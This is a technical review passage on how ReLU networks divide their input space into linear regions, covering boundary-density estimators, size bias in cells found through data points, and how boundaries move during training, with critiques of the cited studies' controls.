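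Humayun and colleagues measured this distortion around 1,000 images in a convolutional network. It stayed small for radii up to 0.014, but for larger radii it grew almost exponentially with depth. A smaller radius reduces distortion but also leaves fewer boundaries to count, so the estimate needs more points. Reporting results for several radii helps show whether they depend on the radius.

They also tested the method on a 50-layer network with zero biases, where it found every boundary through the origin. This test was easy, at least in the first layer, because such a boundary always separates two opposite corners. A more useful test compared the estimates with SplineCam's exact region counts around 500 training images at 20 stages of training, and the two measures followed similar trends. This supports using the estimate to detect changes, but not as a substitute for the number of cells.

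An earlier method, from *Bounding the Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (Zhu, Lin and Tang, 2020), gives a guaranteed upper bound instead. It calculates how much each neuron's sum could change within a ball around a point. If the sum is too far from zero to change sign, the neuron cannot switch there. If C neurons are not ruled out this way, the ball meets at most 2ᶜ cells. The possible changes accumulate from layer to layer, so growing weights can raise the bound during training even if the number of cells does not increase.

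### Estimating boundary density from gradients

Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, avoid choosing a neighbourhood. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every bias and calculate the expected boundary density at the data points. If zᵢ(x) is neuron i's weighted sum with its trained bias included, the estimate is

LC ≈ Σᵢ E[ ‖∇zᵢ(x)‖ · exp(−zᵢ(x)²/2σ²) / (σ√(2π)) ],

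where ∇zᵢ is the gradient with respect to the input and E is the average over data points and over noise in the earlier layers' biases. This is the earlier formula for expected switches with the noise in place of random starting biases. The full version counts a neuron only if a path of active neurons connects it to the output. Patel and Montúfar omit this condition in practice, which matters only if an entire later layer is off.

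To compute the estimate, we draw noise for the biases, run the network on a data point, calculate every neuron's sum and gradient, and add up the terms. We then average over many draws and points. The gradients take a lot of computation, and Patel and Montúfar report heavy computing and memory demands for larger images.

The noise scale σ determines how far a boundary can be from a point and still affect the measurement there. If the boundary is at distance δ and the gradient has length g, then |z| = gδ, so the noise blurs the boundary over a distance of about σ/g. Patel and Montúfar show maps for σ = 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1, which are smoother at larger σ.

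Changing the size of the weights can therefore change the estimate without moving any boundary. Suppose σ = 0.05, g = 1 and a neuron's boundary is 0.1 away. The neuron contributes 1.08 to the sum. If we double its weights and bias, its boundary does not move, but g becomes 2 and the contribution falls by a factor of about 200, to 0.005. If we also halve the neuron's outgoing weights, the network computes exactly the same function as before.

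A drop in this estimate during training is therefore ambiguous. To separate the causes, we can compare the trained network with a random one whose neurons have similar gradient lengths, or set each neuron's σ in proportion to its gradient length. The second option measures all boundaries over the same distance in input space.

### Using the same places in every network

All of these statistics depend on where we measure them, so we should measure the trained network and its random counterpart on the same points, segments or planes. If the counterpart is the trained network's own starting checkpoint, we can calculate the change at each place and then average the changes. Held-out data are better than training data for studying the partition around new inputs.

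The repeats should vary the split between training and test data as well as the starting weights, because a result might otherwise depend on a few unusual test cases. Different splits of one dataset share most of their records, so varying the split cannot show whether the result holds for other datasets.

Measurements away from the data show whether a change is specific to the data or affects the whole input space. Zhu and colleagues measured 1,000 training images, 1,000 test images and two sets of 1,000 random images. But boundary density can differ between random and real images even before training. An image of 784 pixels with random values between 0 and 1 is about 16 from the origin, while a typical handwritten digit is about 9 away. In an untrained network with very small biases, boundary density is inversely proportional to this distance, so the random images have about 44% less boundary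 around them. Scaling the random images to the same distance from the origin as the digits removes this difference. We should then compare the change near the data with the change elsewhere, since the two places may have differed before training.

### Why the network is the unit of replication

We can learn a lot about one network by measuring thousands of segments in it, but very little about how much networks vary. Many of the segments also share endpoints, since 100 data points give 4,950 pairs.

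Suppose we measure these pairs in one trained network and one random network, and the averages differ by one switch. If counts within a network have a standard deviation of 10, treating the pairs as independent gives a standard error of

10 × √(2/4,950) = 0.20.

The difference is then five standard errors, with a p-value below one in a million.

We now include the variation between networks. The standard deviation across the untrained breast-cancer networks is 3.3, so the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of 3.3 × √2 = 4.7. A difference of one switch is 0.2 of that, and two random networks would differ by at least one switch about 83% of the time.

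More segments would not help. With k networks and m independent segments in each, the variance of the overall average is

τ²/k + s²/(km),

where τ is the standard deviation between networks and s is the standard deviation between segments within a network. With τ = 3.3 and s = 10, reducing m from 4,950 to 50 raises the standard error by only 9%. Reducing the number of networks from 20 to 5 doubles it. Computing time is therefore better spent on more networks than on more segments.

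A large effect can be detected with only a few networks. Training lowered the number of switches between malignant cases by 24.1%, or about 11. If trained networks vary as much as untrained ones, five of each would give a standard error of 2.1, and the difference would be more than five standard errors.

In Humayun and colleagues' measurements of distortion, the confidence interval over 1,000 images is so narrow that it is almost invisible, but all the images went through the same convolutional network. The interval reflects uncertainty about that network's average and doesn't account for variation between training runs.

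Patel and Montúfar used six training runs in one experiment and eight in another, which gives some evidence about variation between networks. If a statistic moves in the same direction in all six runs, a two-sided sign test, which uses only the directions of the changes, gives a p-value of 2/2⁶ = 0.031. If it does so in all eight, the p-value is 0.008. Measuring more points in each run cannot lower these p-values.

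## Cell shapes and the bias from finding cells through data points

Researchers who cannot enumerate all of a network's cells often pick data points and study the cells that contain them. A point is more likely to land in a large cell than in a small one, and large cells tend to have more facets, so cells found this way can have unusually many neighbours even in a network that has learned nothing.

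### Why a chosen point lands in a large cell

Suppose a segment of length 10 is divided into four gaps of length 1 and one gap of length 6. The average gap has length 2. But a point dropped at random lands in the long gap 60% of the time, so the gap it lands in has an average length of 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 1 = 4.

The same reasoning works for cells. A typical cell is one drawn with equal chance from all cells, and a point-selected cell is the one that contains a chosen point. Let V be the volume of a typical cell and F its number of facets. If the point falls anywhere with equal probability, the point-selected cell has an average volume of E[V²]/E[V], and its average number of facets is

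E[VF]/E[V] = E[F] + Cov(V, F)/E[V],

where Cov is the covariance. Point-selected cells therefore have more facets on average whenever volume and facet number are positively correlated. They need not be. If all the boundaries in a plane run either north–south or east–west, every cell is a rectangle. Choosing cells through points then raises the average area but leaves the number of sides at four.

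### The Poisson hyperplane tessellation

The standard model for calculating this bias is the Poisson hyperplane tessellation, which divides space with infinitely many random hyperplanes. Kabluchko (2021), in *Face numbers of high-dimensional Poisson zero cells*, constructs it from a Poisson process, which scatters points along a line independently and at a constant average density. Each point T gets a direction drawn uniformly at random and defines the hyperplane perpendicular to that direction at signed distance T from the origin. Only finitely many hyperplanes reach any bounded region. Shifting or rotating the whole pattern does not change its statistics, so results for the cell containing the origin also hold for the cell containing any other point chosen in advance.

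A typical cell of this tessellation has the same average number of faces of every dimension as a cube, which means 2d facets and 2ᵈ corners. This facet count matches the limit for one hidden layer. Rényi and Sulanke found that in the plane, the cell containing a fixed point has π²/2, or about 4.93, sides on average. Schneider and others found its average number of corners in higher dimensions. *Expected f-vector of the Poisson Zero Polytope and Random Convex Hulls* (Kabluchko, 2019) then gave an exact formula for its average number of faces of every dimension. In three dimensions, this cell has 2 + 2π²/3, or about 8.58, facets on average.

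| Inputs | Average facets, typical cell | Average facets, cell containing a fixed point | Average volume of the second, relative to the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4.93 | 4.93 |
| 3 | 6 | 8.58 | 13.2 |
| 5 | 10 | 17.6 | 104 |
| 8 | 16 | 34.5 | about 2,600 |
| 10 | 20 | 47.8 | about 23,000 |

The volume ratio equals the average number of corners of the cell containing the fixed point. A crossing of d hyperplanes is a corner of that cell if no other hyperplane separates it from the point, so the average number of corners is the density of crossings multiplied by the cell's average volume. A typical cell has 2ᵈ corners on average, and 2ᵈ cells share each corner, so there is one crossing per cell, and the density of crossings is one divided by the average volume of a typical cell. A polygon has as many corners as sides, which is why 4.93 appears twice in the first row. *Poisson polyhedra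 in high dimensions* (2014) extends this kind of identity from corners to faces of other dimensions.

A related identity explains the extra facets. If we draw a second, independent set of random hyperplanes with the same density, the average number that cut the cell containing a fixed point equals that cell's average number of facets. *Poisson hyperplanes in constant curvature spaces* (2026) recovers this identity as a special case. More hyperplanes cut a larger cell on average, so the bias towards large cells brings a bias towards many facets.

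The bias is large compared with the variation between cells. A formula by Miles and Schneider implies that the number of sides of a typical cell in the plane has a standard deviation of 0.97, so choosing the cell that contains a given point shifts the average by almost one standard deviation. The bias also grows with the number of inputs, d. For large d, Kabluchko's average number of facets for the cell containing a fixed point is close to 1.45 × d^(3/2), compared with 2d for a typical cell.

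### When a random first layer resembles the model

A wide first layer with random weights and biases looks like a Poisson tessellation inside a small window, because each of its many boundaries has a small chance of cutting the window and the density of boundaries hardly changes across it. With Gaussian weights, the boundaries near the origin also have uniformly random directions. Farther out they tend to run outwards, and the averages in the table no longer apply exactly. Schneider proved that uniformly random directions give the cell containing a fixed point the most corners on average, so in the plane uneven directions can only reduce the average of 4.93 corners.

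The resemblance to a Poisson tessellation is poor when there are few neurons per input dimension. Every cell of the tessellation is bounded, but a layer of eight neurons with five inputs has only 21 bounded cells out of 219. Small layers still have the size bias, though. For eight neurons with two inputs and Gaussian weights and biases, the finite version of Kabluchko's formula, corrected for unbounded cells, gives an average of 4.4 sides for the cell at the origin, compared with 3.46 over all 37 cells.

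When there are many inputs, even a network with many neurons can have too few for the Poisson model to apply. For 784 inputs, the model predicts an average of about 31,800 facets per cell. The modified LeNet-5 that Fan and colleagues studied has fewer neurons than that, and the cells they sampled averaged 1,677 facets, so the Poisson model is not a usable baseline for that network.

The Poisson model also fails when the biases are zero. Dirksen, Mendelson and Stollenwerk (2022), in *Sharp estimates on random hyperplane tessellations*, point out that hyperplanes through the origin cannot separate two points on the same ray from the origin. The cells are cones, and near a data point they look like long prisms pointing away from the origin. Only the cross-section of a prism is random, so the averages for a wide layer are those of the Poisson model with one dimension fewer. With three inputs,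 a typical cell has close to 4 facets on average and the cell containing a data point has about 4.93, instead of the 6 and 8.58 of the three-dimensional Poisson model.

The table is only a rough guide for later layers, whose boundaries bend and depend on earlier boundaries. For those layers, it is safer to simulate random networks with the same architecture.

### Cells that contain training data

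Gaines and Bi found that cells containing training data have more neighbours than other cells. They used one network for each of three datasets.

| Dataset | Inputs to the part studied | Hidden layers studied | Cells examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 5 | 8, 8, 8 | All |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 10 | 64, 64 | 8 million, plus cells containing data |
| California Housing (house prices) | 8 | 128 | 8 million, plus cells containing data |

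For the two image datasets, they treated the early layers as a feature extractor and studied only the later layers, so the "inputs" are the extractor's outputs. In all three networks, cells containing any of 10,000 sampled training points tended to have more than 2d neighbours, which is above the average for the whole partition.

Gaines and Bi write that more work is needed to explain why training puts data in such cells. That wording assumes training is the cause, but neither their main experiments nor their appendices include untrained networks or cells found through random points. Size bias should produce a difference in the same direction without any training.

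We can estimate how large that difference should be for the housing network, because it has only one hidden layer. If its boundaries are in general position, it has about 1.53 trillion cells with an average of 15.86 facets. For a random layer of the same shape with Gaussian weights and biases, Kabluchko's finite formula gives an average of 33.7 facets for the cell at the origin. The average falls to about 31 for cells containing points much farther from the origin than the boundaries are, because some of those cells are unbounded and have fewer facets. In a random network, the data would therefore lie in cells with about twice as many facets as the average cell.

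Gaines and Bi plot histograms and the text doesn't report averages, so it is unclear whether their housing data lie in cells with more or fewer than 33.7 neighbours on average. Their histograms also count each cell once, however many data points it contains, while 33.7 is an average over points. If large cells hold many points each, counting them once weakens the size bias. A fair comparison needs to treat the trained and random networks the same way.

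The cells without data are not a representative sample either, except in the MNIST network. The 8 million housing cells are about one in 190,000 of the total, and a breadth-first search tends to reach well-connected cells first. This probably raises the neighbour counts of the cells without data and makes the gap look smaller than it is.

Gaines and Bi report in their appendix how the MNIST network's cells changed during training. After each epoch (a full pass through the training data), they recalculated all the cells and found which ones contained the same 10,000 data points. The points gradually came to lie in cells with more neighbours. This is better evidence of an effect of training than the final histograms, because size bias was present at every epoch. However, the strength of the bias can change as boundaries move. The feature extractor was also trained, so the points could move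 within the five-dimensional space. Including an untrained network at the start of the sequence, and locating random points at every epoch, would help to separate these explanations.

Gaines and Bi also compared bounded and unbounded cells. In the two image classifiers, cells with data were unbounded more often than cells in general, but in the housing network they were unbounded less often. They suggest that a classifier concentrates its complexity between the classes, leaving the data in the outer cells, while a regression network has to fit the data points closely. The position of the data could also explain the difference. The housing inputs were normalized, which usually centres them, but the classifiers' inputs came from a ReLU layer and cannot be negative. Even in a random network, points far from where most boundaries cross would tend to lie in unbounded cells. One network per dataset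 is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### A control for size bias

The most direct control is to find the cells that contain the same data points in random networks of the same architecture, with weights and biases matched in scale. If the trained network's data cells have about as many facets as the random networks' data cells, size bias and the positions of the data are enough to explain the result. More or fewer facets would be evidence of an effect of training.

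A second control uses random points in the trained network. They should cover the same region as the data at similar distances from the centre, and for the image classifiers they must have no negative coordinates. Using data points and random points in both the trained and the random networks gives four averages. If size bias were the only effect, we would expect the gap between data points and random points to be about the same before and after training. If the gap grew during training, the boundaries would have changed differently around the data than elsewhere.

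Gaines and Bi enumerated all the cells of the MNIST network and measured the volumes of the bounded ones. This allows a third control, matching each bounded cell that contains data with a cell of similar volume that contains none. Matching by inradius, the radius of the largest ball that fits inside a cell, would not control for volume. Gaines and Bi note that inradius and volume were not closely correlated in this network, as expected if some cells are long and thin.

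These controls require much less computation than the original search. In the housing network, 10,000 points need at most 1.28 million linear programs, compared with about a billion for the 8 million cells. Twenty random networks would add about 2.5% to the computation. Training on shuffled labels could then show whether any remaining difference depends on the real labels.

### What recent studies measure about volume and elongation

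Gaines and Bi report the average volume of bounded cells in their small networks trained on random clusters. With four inputs and 16 neurons per layer, the average was 4.3 for one hidden layer, 13.1 for two, 49.9 for three and 107.3 for four. Deeper networks had both more cells and larger ones. This can happen because, under He scaling, later layers of a random network spread their switches more widely around the origin, so they can enclose large cells far from it. Without untrained networks for comparison, we cannot tell how much of the increase comes from training.

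*Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (Muthivhi and van Zyl, April 2026) looks more closely at cell shape, comparing networks trained with labels to self-supervised networks, which learn from altered copies of unlabelled images. It uses SplineCam to draw the cells in a window of the plane through three images from different classes. SplineCam finds every cell in the window, which avoids the bias from choosing cells through data points, although a plane is still more likely to pass through large cells than small ones. The table below gives the results for handwritten digits, with an added column that multiplies the number of cells by their average area. The first three training methods use labels and the other four do not.

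| Method | Cells | Average area | Cells × area | Average eccentricity | Average sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 12,817 | 0.116 | 1,492 | 0.752 | 3.53 |
| Triplet loss | 7,365 | 0.179 | 1,318 | 0.756 | 3.52 |
| SupCon | 11,349 | 0.104 | 1,183 | 0.744 | 3.55 |
| SimCLR | 4,297 | 0.336 | 1,445 | 0.763 | 3.53 |
| MoCo | 8,731 | 0.164 | 1,435 | 0.770 | 3.54 |
| SimSiam | 3,653 | 0.399 | 1,456 | 0.773 | 3.57 |
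| BYOL | 3,730 | 0.392 | 1,464 | 0.799 | 3.54 |

In a window of fixed size, the average cell area is the window's area divided by the number of cells, which is why the added column is roughly constant. The study presents larger cells as a property of self-supervised networks, but average area gives almost no information beyond the cell count, though the spread of areas might add some.

The number of sides is even less informative. If no three boundaries meet at a point and the edges of a square window count as sides, cells have exactly four sides on average, whatever the weights. For example, a line that cuts off one corner of the square leaves a triangle and a pentagon. Leaving out the window's edges lowers the average, but probably not by much when there are thousands of cells. The reported averages of about 3.5 therefore probably result from how the program counts sides. Either way, their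 similarity across methods is not evidence that the methods learn similar partitions.

Elongation can vary, but the study's measure of it depends on how a cell is turned. Muthivhi and van Zyl draw a box around each cell, with sides parallel to the axes, and calculate

eccentricity = √(1 − (short side / long side)²).

A thin cell has an eccentricity close to 1 if it lies along an axis, but close to 0 if it lies along a diagonal, because it then fits in a square box. The typical value of 0.75 corresponds to a box whose short side is about two thirds as long as its long side.

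The differences between methods are also inconsistent across datasets. BYOL had the most elongated cells of the seven methods for handwritten digits but the least elongated for images of clothing, where its value was 0.728 and the highest was SupCon's 0.744. The tables give one value per method and no spread between training runs, so differences this small could be chance.

The study has no separate random counterpart, but it plots cell shapes before training for three of the methods. For SimCLR and SimSiam, training changed the tails of the eccentricity distributions only slightly, making some cells more elongated. Most of the elongation therefore seems to come from the starting weights.

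Muthivhi and van Zyl found a much larger change when they made SimSiam collapse, so that it gave nearly the same output for every image. After about 150 training steps, the window contained only about 5% of the original number of cells, and those cells were much larger. Comparing the network with its initial state shows that training caused this change. Comparing it with a moment-matched network could show whether the new sizes of the weights and biases are enough to explain the change.

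Comparisons of elongation also need to account for the number of facets. *Cells with many facets in a Poisson hyperplane tessellation* (2016) proves that typical cells with many facets are very unlikely to be extremely elongated. So if a trained network's cells with the most facets are not extremely elongated, that is also what we would expect from random hyperplanes.

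## Where boundaries move during training

The earliest measurements suggested that training hardly changes a partition. Hanin and Rolnick trained fully connected networks on handwritten digits to 95–98% test accuracy and found that neither the number of cells along a line nor the distance from a point to the nearest boundary changed much over 20 epochs. Later studies of particular places in the input space found much larger changes.

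### Totals along a line

Hanin and Rolnick counted the cells along whole lines through the origin and a training image, using 100 lines in each of six training runs. In a network with N neurons, the number of cells along a line started very close to N and stayed near it. They also measured the distance to the nearest boundary from 10,000 random points with the same mean and variance as the training images. The average distance stayed roughly between 0.4/N and 1.5/N, and real images gave similar results.

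Early in training, the number of cells fell slightly while the distances grew, and then both changes reversed. Hanin and Rolnick suggest that a network first learns general patterns, which need few cells, and later memorises individual images, but they call this speculation.

The count along a whole line could not change much. A line crosses every first-layer hyperplane exactly once unless the two are parallel, so in a network with three equal layers, a third of the neurons contribute the same number of switches regardless of training. Switches can also move along the line without changing the count. The distance, however, depends on where the boundaries are, and it varies nearly fourfold, from 0.4/N to 1.5/N.

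### Counts in a window

Qi and Wei (2023), in *The Evolution of the Interplay Between Input Distributions and Linear Regions*, repeated the line count in small networks and again found about one cell per neuron throughout training. However, the number of cells in a square around the data rose by 50% to 130%. The networks had two inputs and three hidden layers, and were trained on 1,000 points for 100 epochs.

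| Neurons per layer | Cells before training | After training, Two Moons | After training, Gaussian Quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 206–207 | 467 | 436 |
| 32 | 1,151–1,154 | 1,725 | 2,505 |
| 64 | 4,112–4,113 | 7,082 | 8,579 |

Crossings that moved into the square from outside could account for the whole rise in its cell count, without any new cells in the plane as a whole. A network with N neurons and two inputs has roughly N²/2 cells in the whole plane, or about 4,608 for three layers of 32. The square held 18–25% of that estimate before training and 37–54% afterwards. Smaller biases relative to the weights would also pull crossings inwards, so the trained network should first be compared with a moment-matched one.

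Random labels change the count even more. In *Expressivity Saturation*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained networks with three layers of 32 neurons on random points with random labels. Each network started with about 1,151 cells in the square.

| Training points | After 10 epochs | After 100 epochs | After 50,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 938 | 1,219 | 2,436 |
| 500 | 949 | 1,511 | 4,229 |
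| 1,000 | 1,030 | 1,288 | 3,152 |
| 2,000 | 824 | 1,457 | 1,925 |
| 5,000 | 796 | 289 | 621 |
| 10,000 | 838 | 41 | 41 |

In every row, the number of cells falls by 11–31% in the first ten epochs, much as Hanin and Rolnick's line counts did. After that, it grows if the network can fit the points and collapses if there are too many to fit. Eight lines in general position make 37 cells and nine make 46, so a count of 41 suggests that most of the 96 neurons no longer have a boundary in the square. The labels had no relation to the inputs, so neither the growth nor the collapse reflects a task. A large change in the number of cells is therefore poor evidence of learned structure, though it is good evidence that training had an effect.

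The collapse also depends on the training method. With 5,000 points, the count after 10,000 epochs was 452 under the usual Adam optimizer and 962 under plain stochastic gradient descent. Qi and colleagues treat both as collapsed, but 962 is only 16% below the starting count.

The reported results cover five random seeds, but the runs probably share their starting weights. The starting cell counts differ by only a few cells across seeds and experiments, while independent random networks of this size should differ by at least dozens.

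### Region migration

Humayun and colleagues trained networks for much longer and estimated local complexity by counting the boundaries in a small neighbourhood of each data point. The count usually fell, rose and then fell again. In one experiment, they trained a four-layer network, 200 neurons wide, on 1,000 digit images in batches of 200. The count rose until about the time the network fitted its training images. The second fall began after roughly 10,000 steps, or 2,000 passes through the images.

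The same late fall occurred in convolutional networks trained on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photograph sets, in ResNet18 trained on two photograph datasets, and in a small GPT language model trained on Shakespeare. The first fall was less consistent, and multiplying the starting weights and biases by eight removed it.

During the second fall, the networks also became more robust to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a wrong answer. Accuracy on ordinary test images had levelled off long before. The number of boundaries fell around random points as well as around training and test images, so Humayun and colleagues drew exact two-dimensional slices to find where the boundaries had gone. They saw the boundaries gathering along the decision boundary, and they call this movement region migration.

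These results are compatible with Hanin and Rolnick's. They saw the number of cells dip and then rebound, which matches the first fall and the rise, and their 20 epochs of training may have been too short to show the second fall. The comparison is loose, because Humayun and colleagues also found that the second fall happens earlier with larger training sets.

A slice through a trained network can overstate how much the boundaries have migrated. In an untrained network with very small biases, boundaries cross along rays that leave the origin in random directions, and more of these rays hit a plane per unit area where it is closest to the origin. On a plane through three images equally far from the origin, the middle of their triangle has about 1.8 times as many cells per unit area as the corners if the images are 60° apart, and about 5.2 times as many if they are 90° apart. The decision boundaries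 between three classes also run through the middle, so a dense middle and sparse corners can look like migration even though random weights would produce part of this pattern. The evidence for migration is the change in cell density during training, measured on the same plane and around the same points.

The late fall does not depend on meaningful labels either. When Humayun and colleagues gave the digit images random labels, region migration still occurred, but it came later with more images. Migration seems to depend more on fitting points for a long time than on the relation between images and digits.

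Batch normalization is the main exception. When Humayun and colleagues added it after every convolution in their CIFAR-10 network, there were more boundaries near the data, and their number rose for a long time with no initial fall. It later decreased, but by less than without batch normalization, and the network did not become robust to adversarial examples. In a ResNet18 with batch normalization trained on the full ImageNet collection of photographs, the count kept rising. These results fit the way batch normalization holds boundaries close to the centre of each batch. We therefore cannot assume region migration in the many image networks that use it.

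Humayun and colleagues say they have no theory of why the migration happens so late. It makes sense for region boundaries to end up at the decision boundary, because a classifier's output has to bend there, but this doesn't explain the delay, since it applies from the first step of training.

### Large activations as a cause

Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, attribute the retreat of boundaries to massive activations, a few internal signals that grow far larger than the rest. Suppose a neuron has a weight vector of length 1 and no bias, and its weight on one very large input signal is 0.5. If that signal is 10 and the vector of the other signals has length 1, the large signal adds 5 to the neuron's weighted sum and the others can cancel at most 0.87 of it. The neuron's boundary is then at least 4.1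 away from this input in the layer's input space. One large signal can push away the boundaries of a whole layer this way if every neuron's weight on it is large enough.

Massive activations rose as local complexity fell in several kinds of network, including the Pythia language models during their original training. The test for a causal link was to set the largest activations to zero in three trained models and measure local complexity again.

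| Model | Activations zeroed | Local complexity, intact | Largest zeroed | Random ones zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny (images) | 4 | 47.6 | 62.0 | 47.2 |
| GPT (Shakespeare) | 4 | 11.7 | 43.1 | 11.6 |
| Pythia 160M (text) | 6 | 2,483 | 3,256 | 2,518 |

Boundaries returned when the large activations were zeroed, and the GPT's accuracy fell from 63% to 26% in the same test. Zeroing randomly chosen activations disturbs the network much less, because most of them are small. The comparison therefore can't show whether boundaries returned because those particular activations were removed or because the network was heavily disturbed. A fairer control would change other activations by the same total amount.

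If the mechanism is right, region migration looks less like learned geometry. Fahradyan and colleagues cite earlier work in which replacing massive activations with their average values hardly affected a language model, so these activations behave like large biases. A random network with equally large effective biases would also have few boundaries near its data, but nobody has yet compared such a network with a trained one. The mechanism does not by itself explain why boundaries would collect at the decision boundary.

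### Low-rank features

Patel and Montúfar connect the density of boundaries near the data with the dimension of a network's internal signals. For a given input, the derivatives of a layer's weighted sums with respect to the input form a matrix, the Jacobian. Its rank is the number of independent directions in which the layer's signals can move when the input changes slightly. The local rank of layer ℓ, LR_ℓ, is the average rank over the data and over the noise that their definition of local complexity adds to the biases. In practice, they count only the singular values that are at least some small ε. Their theorem states that

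LC / (n₀C) ≤ Σ_ℓ √(G²·LR_ℓ + ε²n_ℓ),

where LC is the local complexity, n₀ is the number of inputs, n_ℓ is the width of layer ℓ, and G is an upper bound on the gradient length of every neuron. C is 1/(σ√(2π)), the highest density of bias noise with standard deviation σ. The theorem assumes:

- a fully connected ReLU network with one output;
- independent Gaussian noise on every bias;
- data with a probability density inside a bounded region;
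- weights for which neighbouring cells never have the same slope, which is true of almost all weights.

The reason for the link takes only a few steps. The noise density never exceeds C, so LC is at most C times the average sum of the neurons' gradient lengths. In a layer of n neurons, that sum is at most √n times the square root of the sum of the Jacobian's squared singular values. If the Jacobian has rank r and no singular value above M, the second factor is at most M√r. Adding up the layers gives

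LC ≤ C·M·Σ_ℓ √(n_ℓ·LR_ℓ).

The printed theorem has n₀ where this calculation has √n_ℓ, and with n₀ the inequality can fail. For example, suppose a network has one input and 100 hidden neurons that all have slope 1 and switch at the same point before noise is added, and the data lie very close to that point. The local complexity is 100C. Every rank is 1, so if the output's slope is at most 1, the printed bound is about 2C for small ε. The corrected bound is 100C, because the hidden layer's one singular value is 10 and is multiplied by √100 = 10.

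With that repair, low-rank features limit local complexity, as long as the singular values stay bounded. The converse is much weaker, because large biases can push every boundary away from the data while the features keep their full rank. Patel and Montúfar prove a bound on the rank in terms of local complexity, but it multiplies the local complexity by exp(η²/2σ²). For the bound to be useful, η has to be large compared with typical weighted sums. If η is ten times the noise level σ, the factor is about 5 × 10²¹.

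In one of their experiments, a four-layer network with 200 neurons per layer learned a map between two sets of correlated Gaussian variables, and its local rank and local complexity dropped suddenly together late in training. On other datasets, the local rank changed in more complicated ways. The researchers also reproduced a late drop in local complexity on 1,000 digit images, along with a gain in robustness. As a partial explanation, they offered a further theorem that bounds the average slope of the output near the data in terms of local complexity.

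Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, typically lowered local complexity in their networks, so weight size and low rank could each help explain a late drop. A random network with the same singular values in every weight matrix would have the same weight size and rank. If the trained network had clearly less boundary near the data than the random one, the directions of its weights or the sizes of its biases would have to contribute to the difference.

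### Switches within and between classes

Özkan and Hirsch provide the best evidence so far that how boundaries move depends on the classes. They split the breast-cancer records into training and test sets in ten ways and trained five networks on each split. The segments within and between classes joined test records, and a control set of segments joined random points unrelated to the data. For each split, they chose the segments once and measured all five networks on them before and after 300 epochs of training, so a change in the count could not come from using different segments. The trained networks classified 97% of test records correctly.

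Before training, the two-layer networks' average counts between malignant cases and between the classes were within 2% of the random-network formula's predictions. Training then changed the counts as follows, with standard deviations across the 50 combinations of split and starting weights.

| Segments | Two layers of 64 | Three layers of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Between malignant cases | −24.1 ± 7.3% | −27.3 ± 7.1% |
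| Between benign cases | −22.5 ± 5.7% | −25.9 ± 5.1% |
| Between the classes | +18.6 ± 5.4% | +15.5 ± 5.3% |
| Between random points off the data | −4.3 ± 1.8% | −9.2 ± 3.0% |

In the three-layer networks, the changes grow with depth.

| Segments | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between malignant cases | −7.7 ± 4.4% | −27.1 ± 11.1% | −48.5 ± 12.4% |
| Between benign cases | −7.6 ± 3.8% | −26.1 ± 6.5% | −45.1 ± 11.0% |
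| Between the classes | +7.6 ± 2.8% | +10.1 ± 6.8% | +30.5 ± 12.1% |
| Between random points off the data | 0.0 ± 0.6% | −10.4 ± 4.1% | −17.7 ± 6.8% |

The zero in the first layer is almost guaranteed. The off-data endpoints are independent Gaussian points with no preferred direction, so the chance that a hyperplane separates two of them depends only on its distance from the origin. Training can therefore turn first-layer boundaries in any direction without affecting this count. Distance also has little effect here. A boundary through the origin separates 50% of such pairs, and one at 0.22 from the origin, a typical distance in these networks before training, separates 48.5%.

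The formula for random networks also helps to rule out weight size as the whole explanation. It gives each expected count as an angle between two endpoints. If the endpoints are equally far from the origin, changing the ratio of bias variance to weight variance makes all the angles larger or all of them smaller. Such a change cannot lower the count within classes by a quarter while raising the count between classes by a fifth, so a moment-matched network should not reproduce the pattern.

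A random network might produce the same signs as the trained networks if we first stretch its inputs along the line that joins the two class averages. Records from different classes lie on opposite sides of the centre, so stretching widens the angle between them, while the angle between records from the same class shrinks because they lie on the same side. A first layer that had learned only to emphasise this direction would therefore produce the same signs in every layer. Comparing the trained networks with these stretched random networks would show whether the trained networks' boundaries contain anything more specific. Training on shuffled labels would also help, since the network might emphasise this direction simply because the records vary a lot along it.

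Further runs on a single split support the pattern but suggest that it weakens with width. Doubling the width reduced the rise between classes from 18.4% to 13.5% in the two-layer network and from 15.0% to 5.9% in the three-layer network. When Özkan and Hirsch varied the bias variance and the length of training, the count on the data segments still fell within classes and rose between them, but the relative sizes of the two changes shifted. With a bias variance of 1 instead of 0.1, the count fell by only 4–11% within classes and rose by 34–41% between them.

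The study covers only one dataset, and its largest network has 384 neurons. Özkan and Hirsch also acknowledge that their off-data segments do not match the geometry of the data segments. Random points in 30 dimensions are nearly always about 90° apart, while records from the same class are separated by smaller angles. Randomly rotating each pair of records about the centre of the data would give control segments with the same lengths and angles.

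### How an average can stay level

The breast-cancer results show how the early and later findings can both be right. Özkan and Hirsch followed one set of two-layer networks through training, averaging over 20 starting points and 200 segments of each kind. The last column below weights their counts by how often each kind of pair would occur if two records were drawn at random from the dataset (14% malignant, 39% benign and 47% mixed).

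| Epoch | Malignant pairs | Benign pairs | Mixed pairs | Off the data | Random pair of records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.7 | 45.7 | 70.7 | 60.5 | 57.4 |
| 20 | 38.7 | 40.4 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 58.5 |
| 100 | 34.9 | 36.8 | 84.2 | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| 300 | 34.0 | 35.8 | 85.7 | 58.5 | 58.9 |
| 600 | 33.7 | 35.4 | 86.1 | 58.5 | 58.9 |

Training raised the average number of switches across all pairs by only 2.5%, but it raised the ratio of switches on mixed pairs to switches on malignant pairs from 1.5 to 2.6. The effect on the partition is therefore easy to miss without the labels. Most of the change happened in the first 20 to 100 epochs, so this shift is not the late migration that Humayun and colleagues describe, although both leave more boundaries between classes than within them.

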